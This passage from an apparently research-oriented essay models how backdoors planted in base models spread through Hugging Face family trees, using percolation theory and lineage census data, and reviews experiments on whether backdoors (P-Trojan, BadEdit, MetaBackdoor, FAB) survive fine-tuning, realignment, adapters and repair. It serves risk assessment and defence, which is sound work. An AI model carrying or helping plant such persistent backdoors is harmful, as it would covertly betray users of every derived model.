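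Each derived model in a tree has exactly one parent, and for some of them that parent is the root. The *branching ratio*, the mean number of models derived directly from each derived model, therefore equals the share of derived models that did not come directly from the root. In the Granite family, that is 128 out of 146, or 0.88. This share is below 1 in every finite tree, so s times the branching ratio is also below 1, and the condition for a large cascade never holds. It fails even when s is 1 and every model in the family is infected, so the threshold is not much use for measuring danger.

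### Reach: what to calculate instead

A direct count works better. Put a backdoor in the root, and let N_d be the number of derived models d generations below it. A child inherits the backdoor with probability s. A grandchild inherits it only if it survives two adaptations in a row, which has probability s², and a model d generations down inherits it with probability s^d. The expected number of derived models that inherit the backdoor, or its *reach*, is

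reach = N₁s + N₂s² + N₃s³ + … = Σ N_d s^d

In a family with 20 children, 60 grandchildren and 120 great-grandchildren, if s is 0.9, the three generations contribute 18, 49 and 87 infected models, for a reach of about 154 out of 200. If s is 0.5, they contribute 10, 15 and 15, for a reach of 40. The reach changes smoothly with s and doesn't jump at any value.

The same formula works for a backdoor in any other model if we count generations from that model and include only models made after the backdoor was in place.

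The formula doesn't require infections in different branches to be independent, because expected numbers always add up. It does require independence *along* each line of descent, and this could easily fail. Suppose half of all backdoors survive every adaptation and the other half never survive any. The average s is 0.5, but a great-grandchild is infected half the time, not one time in eight as the formula gives, and the average reach in the family of 200 is 100 instead of 40. In general, if some backdoors are hardier than others, using the average s gives too low an answer. Calculating the reach separately for each kind of backdoor and then averaging the results corrects this. If quantizing preserves a backdoor more often than fine-tuning does, each step should have its own probability, and the product of these replaces s^d.

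### Growing trees

A backdoor's reach depends on the shape of the family tree, which depends on how people choose which model to adapt. Mathematicians have studied two simple rules for this choice in detail.

Under *uniform attachment*, each new model's maker picks a parent at random from all existing models, with equal chances. Suppose there are n models so far, of which I are infected. The next maker picks an infected parent with probability I/n, and the backdoor then survives with probability s, so the expected number of infected models rises by sI/n. In other words, it grows by a fraction s/n at each step. If s were 1, it would grow in proportion to n, and for smaller s it grows in proportion to n^s. More exactly, the average number of infected models, including the root, approaches

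n^s / Γ(1 + s)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. Γ(1 + s) makes little difference, because it is always between 0.88 and 1 for s between 0 and 1.

The same problem exists in population genetics, where each newborn is either a clone of its parent or a mutant. Baur and Bertoin (2018), in *Weak limits for the largest subpopulations in Yule processes*, give the exact mean number of individuals that still have the ancestor's type. They write it as a sum over individuals, where each term is the clone probability raised to the power of that individual's generation. This is the reach formula averaged over random trees.

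Individual families can be far from the average. Baur and Bertoin point out that, for a fixed s, the infected number divided by n^s settles as the tree grows at a value that varies randomly from tree to tree. It varies because so much depends on whether the backdoor survives the first few adaptations. In the limiting distribution, the standard deviation is about a third of the mean at s = 0.9 and about three-quarters of it at s = 0.5. Baur (2018) proved in *Percolation on random recursive trees* that the variation disappears if s approaches 1 as the tree grows.

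Uniform attachment is unrealistic for AI models because people mostly choose popular ones. Under *preferential attachment*, which produces hubs, the chance of picking a model is proportional to the number of links it has, including the link to its parent.

To see how a backdoor spreads under it, start with a root and one child, and let the tree grow to n derived models. Each of the n links has two ends, so the links of all models add up to 2n. Let W be the total number of links that the infected models have. The next maker picks an infected parent with probability W/2n. If that happens, the parent gains a link whether or not the child inherits the backdoor, which adds 1 to W. With probability s, the child is infected too, and its own link adds another 1. The expected increase in W is therefore (1 + s)W/2n, so W grows in proportion to n^((1+s)/2). The infected number grows in proportion to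 W, and the reach works out at about

s · n^a / Γ(1 + a), where a = (1 + s)/2

The exponent (1 + s)/2 is larger than s when s is below 1, so hubs still help a backdoor. The extra 1 comes from the link that each new child adds to its parent. Even a child that loses the backdoor makes its infected parent more popular, which brings the parent more children.

*Supercritical percolation on large scale-free random trees* (Bertoin and Uribe Bravo, 2018) provides a check on the exponent above. The paper lets s approach 1 as the tree grows, with 1 − s = c/ln n for a constant c, and finds that the largest connected group of nodes contains a share e^(−c/2) of the tree under this attachment rule. The exponent implies an infected share of about n^(−(1−s)/2), which is also e^(−c/2) when 1 − s = c/ln n.

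They also allowed a more general rule, in which the chance of picking a model is proportional to its number of links plus a constant b. The same argument as before then gives the exponent

1 − (1 − s)(1 + b)/(2 + b)

which again agrees with Bertoin and Uribe Bravo. A very large b makes popularity irrelevant, and the exponent becomes s, as under uniform attachment. As b gets close to −1, new models nearly all go to models that already have children, the tree looks more and more like a star, and the exponent approaches 1. So one formula covers the whole range from no preference for popular models to an overwhelming one.

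### Four families of the same size

The following table compares families with one infected root and 10,000 derived models. The figures are new calculations from the formulas above, not measurements of real families. In the star, every derived model comes directly from the root. In the chain, each comes from the model before it. The last three columns give the average number of infected derived models.

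| Shape of family | Average generation | s = 0.99 | s = 0.9 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 1 | 9,900 | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Preferential attachment | 5.4 | 9,470 | 5,800 | 544 |
| Uniform attachment | 8.8 | 9,160 | 4,140 | 112 |
| Single chain | 5,000 | 99 | 9 | 1 |

If a backdoor almost always survives, the tree's shape hardly affects the number of infected models, except in the extreme case of the chain. But at s = 0.5, the star has about nine times as many infected models as the preferential tree, which has about five times as many as the uniform tree.

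Hubs make a family tree shallower. Models in the preferential tree are 5.4 generations from the root on average, compared with 8.8 in the uniform tree, so a backdoor has fewer chances to get lost on the way. Limiting how many children a model can have makes the tree deeper. *Yule processes with rare mutation and their applications to percolation* (Berzunza, 2018) studies random trees in which a node can have only a few children. With a maximum of two, a typical node is about 2 ln n generations deep, compared with ln n under uniform attachment. For 1 − s = c/ln n, the share of nodes still connected in one giant group is e^(−2c) with this maximum, e^(−c) under uniform attachment, and e^(−c/2) under preferential attachment.

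How many models a backdoor reaches depends on the infected model's position in the tree as well as the tree's shape. With uniform attachment, a backdoor in the i-th model of a family of n reaches about (n/i)^s models, as long as i is not too small. At s = 0.9 in a family of 10,000, a backdoor reaches about 500 models from the tenth model and 63 from the hundredth, compared with 4,140 from the root.

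### Is there a threshold after all?

In the disease models, an outbreak that can grow without limit also infects a lasting share of a large population. In trees that grow by uniform or preferential attachment, however, the average number of infected models grows without limit for any s above 0, but their share of the family falls towards zero for any s below 1.

*The existence of a giant cluster for percolation on large Crump-Mode-Jagers trees* (Berzunza, 2019) proved this for a broad class of growing trees that includes both kinds. The infected share shrinks to zero if 1 − s is much larger than 1/ln n, and levels off at a positive value only if s gets closer to 1 as the tree grows. The epidemic threshold for the infected share in these trees is therefore s = 1, the opposite of the classic result. In a star, the infected share is s at every size, so the threshold is zero.

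This limit is correct, but it is less reassuring than it sounds because no real family will be large enough to come near it. Under preferential attachment at s = 0.9, the infected share falls from 58% in a family of 10,000 models to 46% in a family of a million. The family would need about 10^39 models for the share to fall below 1%.

A more useful measure may be the survival rate s that a backdoor needs to infect half of a family. In a star, it is 0.5 at any family size. Under preferential attachment, it rises slowly with family size, from about 0.87 for 10,000 derived models to about 0.91 for a million. Under uniform attachment, it rises from about 0.92 to about 0.95 over the same range.

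Hosting platforms don't limit how many children a model can have. If they did, there would also be a threshold for the *number* of infected models. With a limit of two children per model, the reach couldn't exceed 2s + (2s)² + (2s)³ + …, which is finite if s is below 0.5. At s = 0.4, the reach would be at most 4, however large the family became.

So hubs do, in a sense, remove a threshold in family trees, but it is the threshold for whether the count of infected models stays bounded. For most practical purposes, the reach is more informative than either threshold. Estimating the reach requires measuring the number of models in each generation of real families and the value of s for real adaptations.

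### Merged models

The analysis so far assumes that each model has one parent. A merged model has several, which changes some of the mathematics. But merging doesn't create loops, so the eigenvalues stay at zero.

The simplest approach is to treat each parent as a separate chance of infection. Chakrabarti and colleagues do this for computers with several infected neighbours: a node stays healthy only if every neighbour fails to infect it, so they multiply the chances of failure. If parent A is infected with probability p_A and parent B with probability p_B, the merged model is infected with probability

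1 − (1 − s·p_A)(1 − s·p_B)

Suppose A and B are both fine-tuned from an infected root, and s is 0.5. Each is infected with probability 0.5, and their merged model with probability 1 − 0.75² ≈ 44%. An ordinary grandchild of the root would be infected with probability 25%.

This calculation assumes that the parents' infections are independent, but parents often share ancestors other than the root. If one extra model, C, sits between the root and both parents, A and B are each infected with probability 0.25, and the formula gives 23%. But the backdoor has to survive in C before either parent can inherit it, so the correct figure is 0.5 × 44%, or 22%. The error is small here, but it grows when merged models are themselves merged and the same ancestors appear repeatedly.

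For a large family, it is easier to simulate percolation many times and take the average number of models that stay connected to the root. A quick upper limit on the true reach is Σ N_d s^d, where N_d now counts *routes* of d steps from the root instead of models. In a tree, this limit equals the true reach because each model has only one route. In the first example above, the merged model has two routes of two steps each, so the limit is 2 × 0.25 = 50%, compared with the correct 44%.

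A bigger problem is that parents may not act separately at all. When a tool blends two sets of weights, a clean parent doesn't just fail to pass on the backdoor, but may dilute the copy that comes from the other parent. And two siblings that carry the same backdoor from the same ancestor might preserve it much better than two independent chances would suggest, because blending two similar sets of weights may not change them much. If s is 0.3 for a merge with one infected parent, the formula above gives 1 − 0.7² = 51% for a merge with two, and the true figure could well be higher. It would be safer to measure the two cases separately. If q₁ and q₂ are the survival probabilities with one and two infected parents, and the parents' infections are independent, the merged model is infected with probability

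q₁[p_A(1 − p_B) + p_B(1 − p_A)] + q₂p_Ap_B

If the parents are related, the bracket has to be replaced by the actual probability that exactly one parent is infected, and the last product by the actual probability that both are.

Merging also breaks the rule that a line of descent stays clean once it has lost a backdoor, because merging a clean model with an infected relative may bring the backdoor back. A merged model can also inherit backdoors from the roots of two different families. A popular merged model is therefore closer than a root base model to the hubs of epidemic theory, because it can catch an infection from several parents and pass it on to many children. In the cascade condition, a merged model with two parents and 500 children adds 1,000 to the sum of kᵢₙkₒᵤₜ, while an ordinary fine-tuned model with 500 children adds 500 and a root adds nothing.

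## Network data: how strongly a few base models dominate Hugging Face

A backdoor's reach depends on how many derived models a family has in each generation. Several research groups have mapped the links between models on Hugging Face, and their counts are detailed enough for a rough estimate.

### What the censuses counted

On 25 June 2025, Chen and colleagues collected the description pages of all 1,817,398 public models on Hugging Face and recorded the parent models that uploaders had declared. Only 566,022 models were linked to any other. The remaining 69% had no recorded parent or child, though some of these must be derived models whose uploaders left the parent field blank.

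The connected models belong to 25,184 families. About 80% of families have five models or fewer, and only 117 have more than 1,000. The ten largest families hold 32% of all connected models. Chen and colleagues report 31%, but their total omits the tenth family on their list. Direct descent is about as concentrated, since the ten most popular parents have 162,012 direct derived models between them, or 30% of all derived models.

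Laufer and colleagues collected their 1.86 million models at about the same time. They compared the shapes of families by calculating the average number of links between two models in the same tree, which is about 2 in a star and much higher in a long chain. Many families scored low, so they resemble broadcasts, in which one model has many direct children and few later descendants. But a few lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations. The longest that Chen and colleagues found has 40 steps, from Cohere's language model Command R to a model called "command-r-1-layer". The name suggests that somebody removed the model's layers one step at a time, uploading each result, which is not how people normally adapt models.

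Both censuses rely on what uploaders declare, and the totals depend heavily on how researchers collect those declarations. *HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) mapped 334,020 models on 30 June 2025, only five days after Chen and colleagues found 566,022 with links. Much of the gap is probably in adapters, of which Rahman and colleagues counted 79,254. Chen and colleagues counted 427,475 fine-tuned models and adapters together. Subtracting the 191,072 fine-tuning links that Laufer and colleagues found would leave about 236,000 adapters.

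Newer counts are larger but have similar proportions. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, retrieved records of 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026 and built a network of the 685,139 connected ones. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, report that the platform had 2.9 million models by July 2026. About 4.5% of derived models had any children in both Chen and colleagues' data (24,464 of 540,838) and Wei and colleagues' data (29,286 of about 653,000). A backdoor that first appears in a randomly chosen derived model will therefore usually have no recorded children to spread to.

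### Stars and deeper families

The ten largest families in Chen and colleagues' data have two quite different shapes. The table below combines their list of family sizes with their list of the most popular parents. Four of the root models are not on the second list, so each has at most 3,997 direct derived models, the number for the tenth entry.

| Root base model | Derived models | Direct | Further down |
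|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 32,553 | 32,497 | 0.2% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 32,324 | 32,173 | 0.5% |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 30,616 | 30,580 | 0.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 23,871 | 23,792 | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13,724 | at most 3,997 | at least 71% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 11,186 | at most 3,997 | at least 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9,931 | at most 3,997 | at least 60% |
| Gemma 7B | 9,870 | 9,569 | 3% |
| DistilBERT | 9,509 | 9,205 | 3% |
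| Llama 3 8B | 9,260 | at most 3,997 | at least 57% |

In the four largest families, which together hold about a fifth of all connected models, almost every model derives directly from the base. In the Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, most models descend from another derived model. If a backdoor survived half of all adaptations, it would reach half of the Qwen1.5-0.5B family, or about 16,300 models. In the Llama 3.1 8B family, ignoring merges, it would reach at most 4,430 models, or 32%, and fewer if many models are more than two generations from the base.

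One likely reason for the deeper shape is that companies often release both a model trained only on raw text and a version of it fine-tuned to follow instructions. The fine-tuned version is formally a derived model, but it is often the one people want to adapt. Wei and colleagues show Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, as a child of Qwen2.5-7B with a quantized child of its own. A popular model in this position is a hub with one incoming link. If the company's fine-tuning happened to remove a backdoor from the original model, everything made from the fine-tuned version would be free of it too.

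*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) shows the same contrast in a map of about 63,000 models. Language models formed a deep, tangled group with many quantized and merged models. The family of FLUX, an image generator, was also large, but simple and uniform. People adapt image generators mostly by making adapters and rarely quantize or merge them. Even so, most language models are at the ends of branches. In a group of 17,500 models around Mistral 7B, 79% belonged to a set of siblings that had no children.

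### What are the 32,497 children of Qwen1.5-0.5B?

Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, has 32,497 child models, and it seems unlikely that each came from a different person with their own reason to adapt it. No census reports how many were uploaded automatically, but the published numbers contain some clues.

Most of Qwen1.5-0.5B's children can't be fine-tuned models. Laufer and colleagues counted about 193 billion sets of three fine-tuned models that share a parent. A single parent with 10,500 fine-tuned children would account for all of these sets, so no model can have many more fine-tuned children than that. If the two censuses recorded roughly the same models, at least 22,000 of Qwen1.5-0.5B's children must be adapters, quantized copies or merges.

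The models in this family are probably nearly all adapters. Chen and colleagues report that its operations are 52.34% fine-tuning, 1.87% merging and 45.79% quantizing, which are exactly the shares that 56, 2 and 49 models out of 107 would produce. For Qwen1.5-1.8B, the published shares match 34, 2 and 25 out of 61. The percentages seem to leave out adapters, which seem to make up all but about a hundred models in each family.

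The family also almost stopped growing, going from 32,535 models on 12 March 2025 to 32,560 on 2 July. Qwen1.5-1.8B and Gemma 2B, the other two language models with star-shaped families of this size, each lost a few models over the same period, while FLUX.1-dev gained about 10,000 and even DistilBERT, a language model from 2019, gained almost 1,300. If tens of thousands of people had been adapting the three models whose families stalled for their own purposes, some of them would presumably have carried on. A burst of scripted uploads is a better explanation, but confirming it would require checking the uploaders' accounts and upload times.

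A backdoor in Qwen1.5-0.5B could affect a very large number of adapters, but if hardly anyone runs them, that number greatly overstates the harm.

### Do big families keep attracting new models?

In the growing trees of the previous section, popular models kept attracting new children indefinitely. The ten largest model families on Hugging Face also kept growing, but more slowly than preferential attachment predicts. Chen and colleagues found that 18% of newly connected models each week joined one of these families, which they describe as a "rich-get-richer" pattern. But the families already held about 30% of the connected models, so they should have drawn about 30% of the new ones if people chose parents strictly in proportion to their existing links.

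The reason is probably that models go in and out of fashion. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest families grew slowly at first, then quickly, and then hardly at all. Hugging Face (2026) reports that interest in open models tends to peak almost immediately after release and that engagement lasts about six weeks on average. A backdoor present at release is therefore in place during the busiest period of copying. An attacker who tampered with the file a year later would miss many of the fine-tuned and quantized copies people had already made.

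Derived models also have trouble drawing attention away from their parents. Wei and colleagues looked at the 29,286 models that have both parents and children, and counted the new models that appeared within 90 days of each one's release. Let X be the number made from the model itself and not from its parents, Z the number made from its parents and not from it, and Y the number made from both. Their index is

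(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

The measure is 1 if everyone switches to the newer model and −1 if everyone keeps using its parents. The average was −0.53, and the most common value was close to −1. Positive values outnumbered negative ones only for models with about 149 or more children. People who want to make a new model usually go back to the same popular one, which helps explain why many families stay shallow.

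### An estimate of the branching ratio

Laufer and colleagues counted small patterns in the network of fine-tuned models, such as a parent with two children. They used the counts to sample pairs of relatives and compare their descriptions. The calculations below, which do not appear in their paper, use the same counts to estimate the branching ratio.

They found 191,072 parent-child links and 40,922 two-step paths, each leading from a model to its grandchild. Every fine-tuned model in this network has one parent, so there are 191,072 derived models, and the two-step paths count all the children that these models have. The branching ratio is therefore

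40,922 / 191,072 ≈ 0.21

The ratio is below 1 in every finite tree, but a value this low means these families are shallow. Only 21% of fine-tuned models came from another fine-tuned model, compared with 88% of derived models in the Granite family, where the links include quantization.

The counts also give the number of models in each generation. The 10,965 three-step paths correspond to 10,965 models at least three generations from their root. Another 29,957 are grandchildren of a root, and the other 150,150 are direct children. If every root had a backdoor, it would reach about 44% of all fine-tuned models with a survival probability of 0.5, and at most 88% with a survival probability of 0.9. A perfect star would give 50% and 90%, while a preferential tree with 10,000 derived models would give only 5% and 58%. The Hugging Face figures are close to the star's partly because most real families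 are too small to have many generations, so a large family such as Llama 3.1 8B could be much further from a star.

Missing links make families look shallower than they are. When an uploader doesn't declare a model's parent, the model looks like a root and its children look like a first generation. In a hand-checked sample of popular text-generation models, Chen and colleagues found that uploaders had declared a parent for 68.5% of the models that had one. If links are missing at random and at this rate everywhere, the recorded ratio is 68.5% of the true ratio, which would be about 0.31.

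Quantized copies might raise the figure further, because people often quantize models that are already derived from other models. The thousands of adapters made directly from root base models would lower it. Calculating a figure for all kinds of link would require the full network, not just the published counts.

Under the theory for mutual contact, the same network would have an epidemic threshold of about 0.16%, so a backdoor that survived one adaptation in 600 could spread through a large part of it. The threshold is one divided by the average number of further links at a model reached by following a link. That average equals the number of pairs of links that meet at the same model, divided by the total number of links. There are 119,795,843 pairs of siblings and 40,922 two-step paths, or 119,836,765 pairs in all, which gives an average of about 627 and a threshold of 1/627.

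But 99.97% of those pairs are siblings. An infection could pass between siblings only by going from a child up to its parent and then down to another child, and a parent never inherits weights from its child. Without the sibling pairs, the estimated number of onward infections falls from 627 to 0.21, so the formula for mutual contact overstates it by a factor of almost 3,000. Nearly all of the error comes from popular parents, the same hubs that lower the threshold in the classic result.

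### Why the average chain has a length of six

Chen and colleagues also followed every line of descent from a root to a model with no children, and found 1,008,871 chains with an average length of 6. This seems to contradict a branching ratio of 0.21, because it suggests that a typical model is several generations from its root.

The difference is that they counted chains, and one model can be at the end of many. If someone merges three models, each of which is a merge of three others, the result is at the end of at least nine chains. After five rounds, a single model could be at the end of 243. All of these chains are fairly long, so a few heavily merged models can dominate the average.

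If no model had more than one parent, each derived model without children would be at the end of exactly one chain. There are 516,374 such models but about twice as many chains. Merged models are only 2.4% of derived models, yet merging is the most common operation in 48.5% of chains. The ten largest families contain about a third of the connected models but only 17% of the chains.

The language model BAHAMUTH-PURGED-3.2-1B has 65 declared parents, the most of any model. Its quantized copy also has 65, although a quantized model is made from only one. The uploader probably copied the list from the original's description, and records like this add still more chains.

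The average chain length is therefore misleading for calculating reach. At s = 0.5, a backdoor has a less than 2% chance of surviving six adaptations, but most derived models are only one or two adaptations away from a root.

### Is the number of children a power law?

The classic result applies to networks in which the number of links per node follows a power law with an exponent of 3 or less. Rahman and colleagues called the distribution on Hugging Face heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are much more common than in a bell curve, but many distributions besides power laws are heavy-tailed.

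Wei and colleagues fitted a power law to the number of children (directly derived models) per model and found an exponent of 1.92 for models with at least five children. The fit was close, with a gap of at most about 2 percentage points between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions, but they did not report whether another heavy-tailed curve would fit as well or better. The power law also can't hold for arbitrarily large numbers of children, because with an exponent below 2, the average number per model would grow without limit as the network grew. The actual average has to stay near 1, because nearly every derived model has just one parent.

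An exponent of 1.92 is well within the range where hubs would remove the threshold if infection could travel both ways, so the classic result does not fail on Hugging Face for lack of hubs. By this measure, Hugging Face's hubs are more extreme than those in the social network Gowalla, which had an exponent of about 2.4.

The exponent may also depend on how people use the platform at a particular time. A few bursts of scripted adapters can create several of the largest hubs, and these hubs are weak evidence of how most people choose a parent model. However, Wei and colleagues found similar heavy tails for each major type of derivation separately, so adapters alone do not explain the pattern.

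### Merging and other ties between families

Merging is the most likely way for Hugging Face to become like an epidemic network. Laufer and colleagues suggested that as merging becomes more popular, nearly all models might suddenly become connected in a single group.

There is little sign so far that merging is becoming dominant. Chen and colleagues counted 12,799 merged models in June 2025, and Wei and colleagues counted 14,455 in February 2026. That is a 13% increase, while the number of derived models rose by 21%, though the comparison is rough because the two groups collected their data differently. Merging is also mostly confined to language models, where Horwitz and colleagues found it about 35 times more common than in computer vision.

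Merged models can still be influential. In the same study, merged language models had 30% more influence than their unmerged siblings, measured by their descendants' downloads. Horwitz and colleagues warn that merging may not be the cause, since people may simply merge models that are already good.

Most merged models have few parents. Wei and colleagues' network has about 30,000 more links than derived models, and even if all the extra links belong to merged models, these have only about three parents each on average. In Chen and colleagues' lists, none of the ten models with the most parents is also among the ten with the most direct derived models.

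The largest connected group in Wei and colleagues' network contains 43.7% of the models. Rahman and colleagues had earlier reported 61.4%, but their network also included datasets, so two unrelated models could be connected through shared training data. Both figures ignore the direction of links, so they can overstate how many models one backdoor could reach. If someone merges a Llama model with a Mistral model, the two families become part of one group, but within the Mistral family, a backdoor in Llama can reach only the merged model and whatever people make from it.

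The network doesn't show some ties between base models. Hugging Face reports more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen models, several times as many as in any single family, because "Qwen" covers many root base models of different sizes and versions. Laufer and colleagues treat even Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B as unrelated, which is correct for a backdoor in one set of weights. But an attacker who tampered with training data that a company uses for several models might infect several roots at once, and the backdoor's potential reach would then be the combined size of their families.

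### Downloads

Reach counts every infected model equally, although some models are used far more than others. According to Hugging Face, the 200 most popular models, about 0.01% of the total, receive 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads each.

Chen and colleagues found that models with at least one derived model account for 82% of downloads, though they make up less than 3% of the models on the platform. Derived models account for about 15% of downloads. The two groups overlap because some derived models have derived models of their own. When Chen and colleagues divided each chain into three equal parts, models in the first part averaged 469,382 downloads and those in the last part averaged 1,029.

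If downloads are a fair guide to use, an infected root base model would do most of its damage to people who download the root itself. How often backdoors survive fine-tuning would make no difference to these users. The families with the most derived models are also not necessarily the most important, since a family of 32,000 unused adapters could have far fewer users than a single popular model with no derivatives.

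Downloads are an imperfect guide, however. Automated systems download small models repeatedly, which inflates their counts. Anyone who runs an adapter also has to download its parent, so some downloads of base models come from users of derived ones. Hugging Face attributes 39% of downloads in 2025 to models from independent developers, many of whom quantize or adapt other people's models. That is hard to reconcile with a share of only 15% for derived models, unless many of the independent developers' models have no declared parent.

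## Controlled experiments: how often a derived model keeps its parent's backdoor

The shape of a model family tree determines how many chances a backdoor has to spread, but not how often it survives each adaptation. Researchers measure survival by planting a backdoor in a model, adapting the model as an ordinary developer might, and testing whether the backdoor still works.

These experiments usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the attacker's intended behaviour. The survival probability s is slightly different because it treats a derived model as either infected or clean, while a child whose backdoor works on 40% of triggered prompts is somewhere in between. A reasonable stand-in for s is *retention*, the child's success rate divided by its parent's. If a backdoor works 80% of the time in the parent and 40% of the time in the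 child, retention is 0.5.

Success rates also need a clean control, because models without a backdoor misbehave too. If a backdoor is meant to make a model answer harmful requests, a small model that already answers most of them will score highly on the attacker's test with or without the backdoor. Some studies report only a clean model's accuracy after the same training. This shows whether a user would notice a loss of quality, but not how often the clean model would have passed the attacker's test.

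### Full fine-tuning

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted backdoors in three small language models with roughly 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B). The models classified short texts as positive or negative, and the trigger made them reply that they could not answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on clean examples, which was a hard test for the backdoor because the examples came from the same task they had poisoned.

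BadNet, a standard method from 2017, mostly failed the test. Its success rate fell from 100% to 70% in the smaller Qwen model, from 46% to 0% in the larger one and from 87% to 4% in Llama. A variant with a trigger optimized to work well at release started at 100% in all three models and ended at 91%, 4% and 77%, in the same order. The same backdoor can therefore survive almost intact in one model and almost disappear from another of similar size.

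Cui and colleagues' own attack, P-Trojan, uses a trigger optimized for persistence, so that ordinary training tends to reinforce the backdoor. It stayed at 100% in all three models. These models were also slightly more accurate than clean ones after the same fine-tuning, so a user who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

The study's fourth method, BadEdit, alters a model's weights directly. It worked on only 49–69% of triggered prompts at release but still worked on 48–54% after fine-tuning, which Cui and colleagues count as strong persistence. But a model that ignored the trigger might score about as well. BadEdit usually aims to make the model answer "negative" in this task. If Cui and colleagues kept that goal and tested on all the texts, a model that ignored the trigger would still score about 50%, because about half the texts are negative. They don't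 report a clean model's success rate, which would have settled the question.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found further evidence of this in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, where they reran many published attacks on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They counted an attack as successful on a text only if the trigger changed a correct answer into the attacker's answer. BadEdit succeeded on 21%, 2% and 11% of texts in three models on the same task, although its inventors had reported nearly perfect results on the much older GPT-2.

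Fine-tuning on an unrelated task can also leave a backdoor partly working. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from whoever deployed it. After the model was fine-tuned to sort news articles by topic, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base.

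Safety training is another common way to adapt a model. Li, Liu and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes models answer harmful requests when the trigger is present. Its inventors had concluded from experiments on Llama 2 7B Chat that such backdoors generally survive *realignment*, further training on examples of refusals. Li, Liu and colleagues found that results varied widely across five newer models. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered.

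| Model | With trigger, before realignment | With trigger, after | Without trigger, before | Without trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 84 | 86 | 78 | 70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 82 | 88 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 64 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 56 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The results without the trigger act as a control. Llama 3.2 1B answered most harmful requests without the trigger, so adding it made little difference even before realignment. Llama 3.2 3B ended up answering every harmful request with or without the trigger. The harmful behaviour survived, but it was no longer hidden, so it no longer counted as a backdoor. The backdoor got slightly stronger in two models and nearly disappeared in Qwen3 4B Instruct.

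Even that last drop, from 56% to 6%, could largely reflect how unstable the backdoor was in this model. When Li, Liu and colleagues used the same attack on the same model in two other experiments, it worked on only 4% and 8% of requests before any attempt to remove the backdoor.

Methods designed to repair a model weren't dependable either. One of them, Safe LoRA, adjusts fine-tuned weights to bring them closer to those of a safety-trained model. Li, Liu and colleagues applied it to six models with a different backdoor, which initially had a success rate of 100% in every model. The rate fell to 0% in one model, 51% in another and 80% in a third, and stayed at or near 100% in the other three. If deliberate repair fails this often, there is little reason to expect fine-tuning for another purpose to remove a backdoor reliably.

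### Adapters

An adapter leaves its parent's weights unchanged but changes the model's output, which can be enough to suppress the parent's backdoor while the adapter is attached.

Some derived models keep their parent's backdoor almost fully intact. Li, Liu and colleagues took copies of RoBERTa, an older language model, that other researchers had poisoned with one of two backdoors. They trained two types of adapter on each copy for two classification tasks. The backdoors worked at least 99.7% of the time in all eight combinations of backdoor, adapter and task. With a defence built into the training, they worked between 4% and 100% of the time.

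In *Dormant Backdoor* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues found much more variation in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They planted three existing backdoors in it, each of which worked at least 83% of the time before the adapters were trained. They then trained the adapters with the popular LoRA method, using only 16 images per category.

How well the backdoors survived depended on which images the attacker had used. When these came from the same dataset as the user's images but from different categories, BadNet still worked 82% of the time on average across five datasets. When the attacker had used only ImageNet, a large general collection, the average was 37%, ranging from 4% to 64% across individual datasets. Blended, another older attack, fell from 84% to 51%. BadCLIP, designed specifically for this kind of model, averaged about 88% in both cases.

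The lower figures are probably more relevant to a popular base model, since an attacker can't know what thousands of users will use it for. Real projects may also train longer and on more images, which could erase more of the backdoor. But if a user detaches or replaces the adapter, the backdoor may work again.

### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

*Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2026) showed that fine-tuning can activate a backdoor. Its attack, FAB, produces a model that behaves normally until a user fine-tunes it, even on harmless data. Until recently, most researchers treated fine-tuning on clean data as something a backdoor had to survive.

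In one experiment, Gloaguen and colleagues backdoored Llama 3.2 1B so that fine-tuning would trigger it to mention a brand name. The model mentioned the brand in 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning. This rose to 48% after fine-tuning on medical questions, 28% after mathematics and 11% after code, but fell to 0.1% after general instructions. A clean model never exceeded 0.1% after fine-tuning on any of these datasets. They also made a version that requires both fine-tuning and a keyword in the prompt.

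The control matters more in the second experiment, where the hidden behaviour was to answer harmful requests. The compromised Llama 3.2 3B answered 3% of them at release and 56–95% after fine-tuning, depending on the dataset. But the clean version also rose, from 4% to 11–43%, because ordinary fine-tuning often weakens a model's safety training. The attack accounts for the difference between the two models, which is still large.

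FAB's strength depends heavily on choices the attacker doesn't control, although Gloaguen and colleagues call it robust. With the medical data and standard settings, FAB made the brand name appear in 44% of answers on average over five runs. This dropped to 9% when the user trained an adapter, to below 5% at each of the three other learning rates the researchers tried, and to below 3% with either of two other optimizers. An attacker with a popular base model may not mind, since even a small fraction of thousands of derived models is still many models.

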